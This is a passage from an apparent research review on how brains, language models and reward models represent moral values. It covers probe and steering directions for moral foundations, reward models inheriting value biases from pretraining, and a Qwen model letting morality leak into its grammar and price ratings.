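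A signal that carries over between domains might reflect something more general than wrongness, such as how unpleasant a story is. The researchers tested this with an existing model that uses brain activity to predict how bad a picture makes someone feel. In the main sample, its predictions correlated with wrongness ratings at 0.46, compared with 0.78 for the wrongness model. The wrongness model barely predicted how bad the pictures made people feel (0.04). Unpleasantness therefore seems to account for some of the shared signal but not all of it. However, the wrongness model was trained on written stories, so it might have done badly on photographs anyway.

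## How language and reward models represent different moral values

Language models are easier to study this way than people because researchers can record every activation exactly and change it while the model runs. A reward model starts out as a language model, so what that model learned about how care relates to fairness may affect how the reward model's scores for one carry over to the other.

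### Finding a direction and testing it

For each text, a layer of the model produces a long list of numbers h, its activations. To find a direction for care, a researcher collects some texts about care and some that aren't, then trains a probe to tell them apart:

P(text is about care) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The weights w give the direction. The probe labels a text as care when w · h is greater than −b, so b sets the threshold. A simpler method, which needs no training, is to average the activations for each group of texts and subtract one average from the other.

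Even a very accurate probe may rely on information that has no effect on what the model writes. To check, researchers add the direction to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering:

h_new = h + α × v

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the push. If the model's answers show more concern for care as α rises and less as it falls below zero, the direction affects its outputs. A large push in any direction will change the answers, so a good experiment also includes random directions of the same length for comparison.

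Suppose a model has only two activations, the direction for care is (0.8, 0.6), and the direction for fairness is (0.8, −0.6). Both directions have length 1. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28, because they agree on the first activation and oppose each other on the second. Steering by one unit towards care therefore raises the fairness score by 0.28.

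Each direction can be used to score two responses and choose between them. Care and fairness always favour the same response if the two differ only in the first dimension, and opposite responses if they differ only in the second. If the differences are equally likely to point in any direction, the two scores agree on 59% of pairs. How often the scores agree therefore depends on how the responses differ as well as on the angle between the directions. ArmoRM's heads are a real example of this.

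### Directions for six moral foundations

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for the five foundations of Moral Foundations Theory plus liberty. The study used three small models from the research institute Ai2, none of which had been post-trained. Each probe was trained on 32 sentences about a moral matter and 32 neutral sentences matched for length, structure and topic. All six probes separated moral from neutral text almost perfectly.

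In the smallest model, the directions for different moral foundations had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, and the similarity was positive for every pair. Six non-moral probes trained the same way, for concepts such as tense, topic and grammaticality, averaged 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the foundations are distinct but share a common component, which might be moral or just reflect emotionally charged writing.

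The non-moral comparison is a fairly weak baseline, because tense and topic have no obvious connection. Directions for six emotions would be a harder test. The choice of neutral sentences also affects similarity a great deal. When six non-moral probes shared the same 40 neutral sentences instead of using matched ones, their average similarity rose to 0.53, twice the average for the moral probes.

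In a replication with published vignettes, directions for the same foundation had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21 across the two sets of texts, while directions for different foundations within either set averaged about 0.4 or more. A care direction therefore tended to be more similar to a fairness direction from the same texts than to a care direction from the other texts. Some of this comes from using only five vignettes per foundation and a shared set of neutral texts, but the results suggest that the directions partly reflect the writing in each dataset.

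The same problem can affect probes for the values of AI assistants. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) looks for the parts of a model that track honesty (using TruthfulQA), harmlessness (using HH-RLHF) and helpfulness (using HelpSteer2). Any difference it finds between two of these values could come from the difference between their datasets.

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping, although with only six foundations the test couldn't have reached statistical significance. Care and sanctity ended up in the same cluster most often. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to their shared concern with protecting the vulnerable, but that explanation is doubtful because sanctity is closer to authority than to care at all three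 layers for which the paper gives full figures.

The overlap between foundations appears early in pretraining. Their average similarity rose from 0.06 before pretraining to a peak of 0.34 after 5,000 steps. A reward model built on such a language model would have related directions for care and fairness before it was trained on any preference labels.

### Why some probes failed on dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also tested the probes on short stories in which two foundations conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more pain. The care and fairness probes still distinguished these stories from neutral text, but the authority and loyalty probes did little better than guessing.

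The paper's explanation is that the probes' directions carried over to the new style of writing but their thresholds didn't. Suppose the original sentences about authority score about 3 and the neutral ones about 1, so the probe's threshold is 2. If stories about authority score 1.5 and neutral stories score −0.5, the probe will label every story neutral, even though the authority story still scores higher in every pair.

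To check this, Reblitz-Richardson ignored the thresholds and counted how often the moral story scored higher than its neutral match along the probes' directions. It did so in more than 95% of pairs for every foundation, including authority and loyalty. This is good evidence that the thresholds were the problem, but it doesn't explain why the scores shifted more for authority and loyalty than for care and fairness.

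A shifted threshold matters less for an ordinary reward model, which only compares responses to the same prompt. It could matter a lot for a safety model that labels single responses safe or unsafe, like DeepSeek's, or for a cost model like the one in *Safe RLHF*, where a score of zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

These results test transfer between styles of text within a single value. The authority probe learned from sentences about authority and then scored stories about authority. A test of transfer between values would use the care direction to rank texts about fairness. The probes also separate moral from neutral text without separating right from wrong, so a story about kindness and one about cruelty could both score high on care.

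### Steering 14 models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues tested whether such directions affect a model's answers. They used 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half base models and half post-trained versions. For each of five foundations, they subtracted a model's average activations on violations of social norms from its average activations on about 200 moral violations, such as a boy laughing at an amputee on the subway.

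They then steered each model along each direction at seven strengths and had it fill in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the targeted foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength. This makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because they tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest response among those that passed their tests, so a single suitable layer was enough for success.

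The 68 successes show each direction's effect on its own foundation, so they provide little evidence about transfer. In a second, more relevant experiment, Yu and colleagues subtracted the average activations for authority from those for care, steered the models along the resulting direction, and gave them Schwartz's values questionnaire, which comes from a different theory. Steering towards care and away from authority should raise concern for others and lower attachment to tradition.

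| Outcome | Predicted change | Models that changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Up | 11 of 14 |
| Benevolence | Up | 11 of 14 |
| Self-transcendence | Up | 10 of 14 |
| Tradition | Down | 11 of 14 |
| Conformity | Down | 10 of 14 |
| Conservation | Down | 11 of 14 |
| Political conservatism | Down | 4 of 14 |

Across the six Schwartz outcomes, 64 of 84 results (76%) changed in the predicted direction. These results are not independent, because self-transcendence is the average of universalism and benevolence, and conservation includes tradition and conformity. The researchers also subtracted each model's average rating, which links the scores further, as in *Value Portrait*. Eight models changed as predicted on all six outcomes, and one changed in the opposite direction on all six.

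The effects were also small. At the strongest setting, the largest predicted change was about a quarter of a point on the rating scale, and some changes that counted as successes were close to zero. Political views barely changed in four of the post-trained models.

The experiment shows that a direction found with one set of moral categories can affect answers about another. But the direction pushes towards care and away from authority at once, so the experiment can't show whether pushing towards care alone would have raised universalism.

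Yu and colleagues interpret the separate directions as evidence that morality has several foundations rather than reducing to harm. This evidence has the same weakness as the brain-scan evidence, because stories about different foundations also differ in content.

### What reward models inherit

If a reward model trained on helpfulness also judges fairness well, this is transfer only if it learned to do so from the helpfulness labels. It may instead have acquired the ability in pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that pretraining can substantially influence a reward model's value judgments.

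Researchers gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score single words as answers. Because a reward model scores any text it receives, researchers can rank a whole vocabulary this way without generating any answers. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

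Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The rankings reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as expected if the models respond to the words' meaning.

The results for moral foundations are weaker. Gemma-based models ranked care words higher as the greatest thing and lower as the worst, relative to Llama-based models. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher in both cases. If a model ranks "authority" higher as both the greatest and the worst thing, that doesn't clearly show that it values authority, because it may just assign the word a higher likelihood as an answer.

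Christian and colleagues traced the main difference back to the language models themselves. In theory, RLHF with a KL penalty λ multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results. Working backwards, the difference between two models' log probabilities acts like a reward that would turn one model into the other. To stop very rare words from dominating, they weighted this difference by the word's average probability:

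score = (p + q)/2 × (log q − log p)

where p is the word's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. If Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20%, the score is −0.44. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model.

They also trained their own reward models on identical data, starting from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during the first third or so of training, but it was still there after 77,000 preference pairs. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. A third reward model, built on Qwen, still differed from both after that much training.

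Reward training changes a model only as much as fitting the labels requires. If few of the comparisons involve loyalty, the model will probably keep its base model's tendencies in scoring loyalty, because changing them would barely reduce the loss. Two reward models could do equally well on held-out helpfulness pairs and still score loyalty differently. This is an inference from the word experiments, which didn't test full responses or values missing from the labels.

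It could explain why Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models got such different results on math solutions depending on whether they were built on GPT-2 or SmolLM2. Training several base models on the same labels is therefore a useful check, since a cross-value result that appears in only one model family probably depends heavily on that family.

### Liberty as a new moral dimension

Knowledge a model already has can also be useful. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed a prompt that asks a language model which moral foundations a text involves. They designed it using data on five foundations, then added liberty. On a set of short vignettes, GPT-4o-mini made one error about liberty, for an F1 score of 0.97, which combines the share of liberty texts the model finds with the share of its liberty labels that are correct. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.87. On a second dataset, both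 models did better than human annotators.

Although liberty was new to the prompt, the language models' training data surely included a great deal about freedom and oppression. The models weren't trained further on the other five foundations, so this isn't transfer in the sense that matters for reward models. The task is also to identify whether liberty is relevant, not to judge whether an act respects it.

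Judging whether a text is about one value, such as loyalty, seems to help a model judge whether it is also about another, such as authority. Asking about all five foundations in one prompt worked better than asking about each separately, and raised the F1 score for authority from 0.21 to 0.43. Giving the model its own answers for the other four foundations before asking about the fifth brought a similar gain.

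Fine-tuning was less reliable than prompting. When Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 50 or 300 labelled examples, it often got worse on new kinds of text, especially for loyalty and sanctity. Even when they fine-tuned on 30,000 examples, the original model with the prompt performed best in 12 of 20 comparisons.

### When a shared direction misleads

A model's scores for two values can also be related when the values themselves aren't. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, had models rate 68 sentences for morality and grammar. The sentences described 17 acts, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings for morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but the correlation was 0.46 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a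 grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar.

Price ratings also wrongly tracked morality. When the sentences mentioned an unrelated object, such as a nurse's watch, the Qwen model's estimates of economic value correlated at 0.73 with morality and only 0.24 with the actual price. The grammar problem appeared mostly in open models, but the price problem also affected some closed ones.

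Good grammar is not evidence of virtue, but Qwen's grammar ratings would seem to pass a cross-value test. They had a correlation of 0.43 with people's moral ratings, so by the arcsine formula they would pick the more virtuous of two sentences roughly 64% of the time. They would still be useless for judging acts described by a careful writer.

Morality affected the model's ratings of grammar and price, but neither affected its ratings of morality. Cosine similarity can't reveal this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. Cho and colleagues found the cause by reversing the activations along the morality direction while the model gave its ratings, which corrected the confusion.

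A shared direction makes it possible for a score trained on one value to help with another, but the score may still be useless or even point the wrong way. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness and harmlessness models relied on many of the same neurons but pushed the mixed model in opposite directions at those neurons.

A more direct test would start from a direction that separates good acts from bad ones. This is closer to what a reward model needs than a direction that separates moral from neutral text. Cho and colleagues built such a direction from 48 good acts and 48 bad ones, and it tracked people's ratings of 464 other moral scenarios. Researchers could find a direction using only acts that involve physical harm, then test how well it ranks acts of unfairness, disloyalty and impurity.
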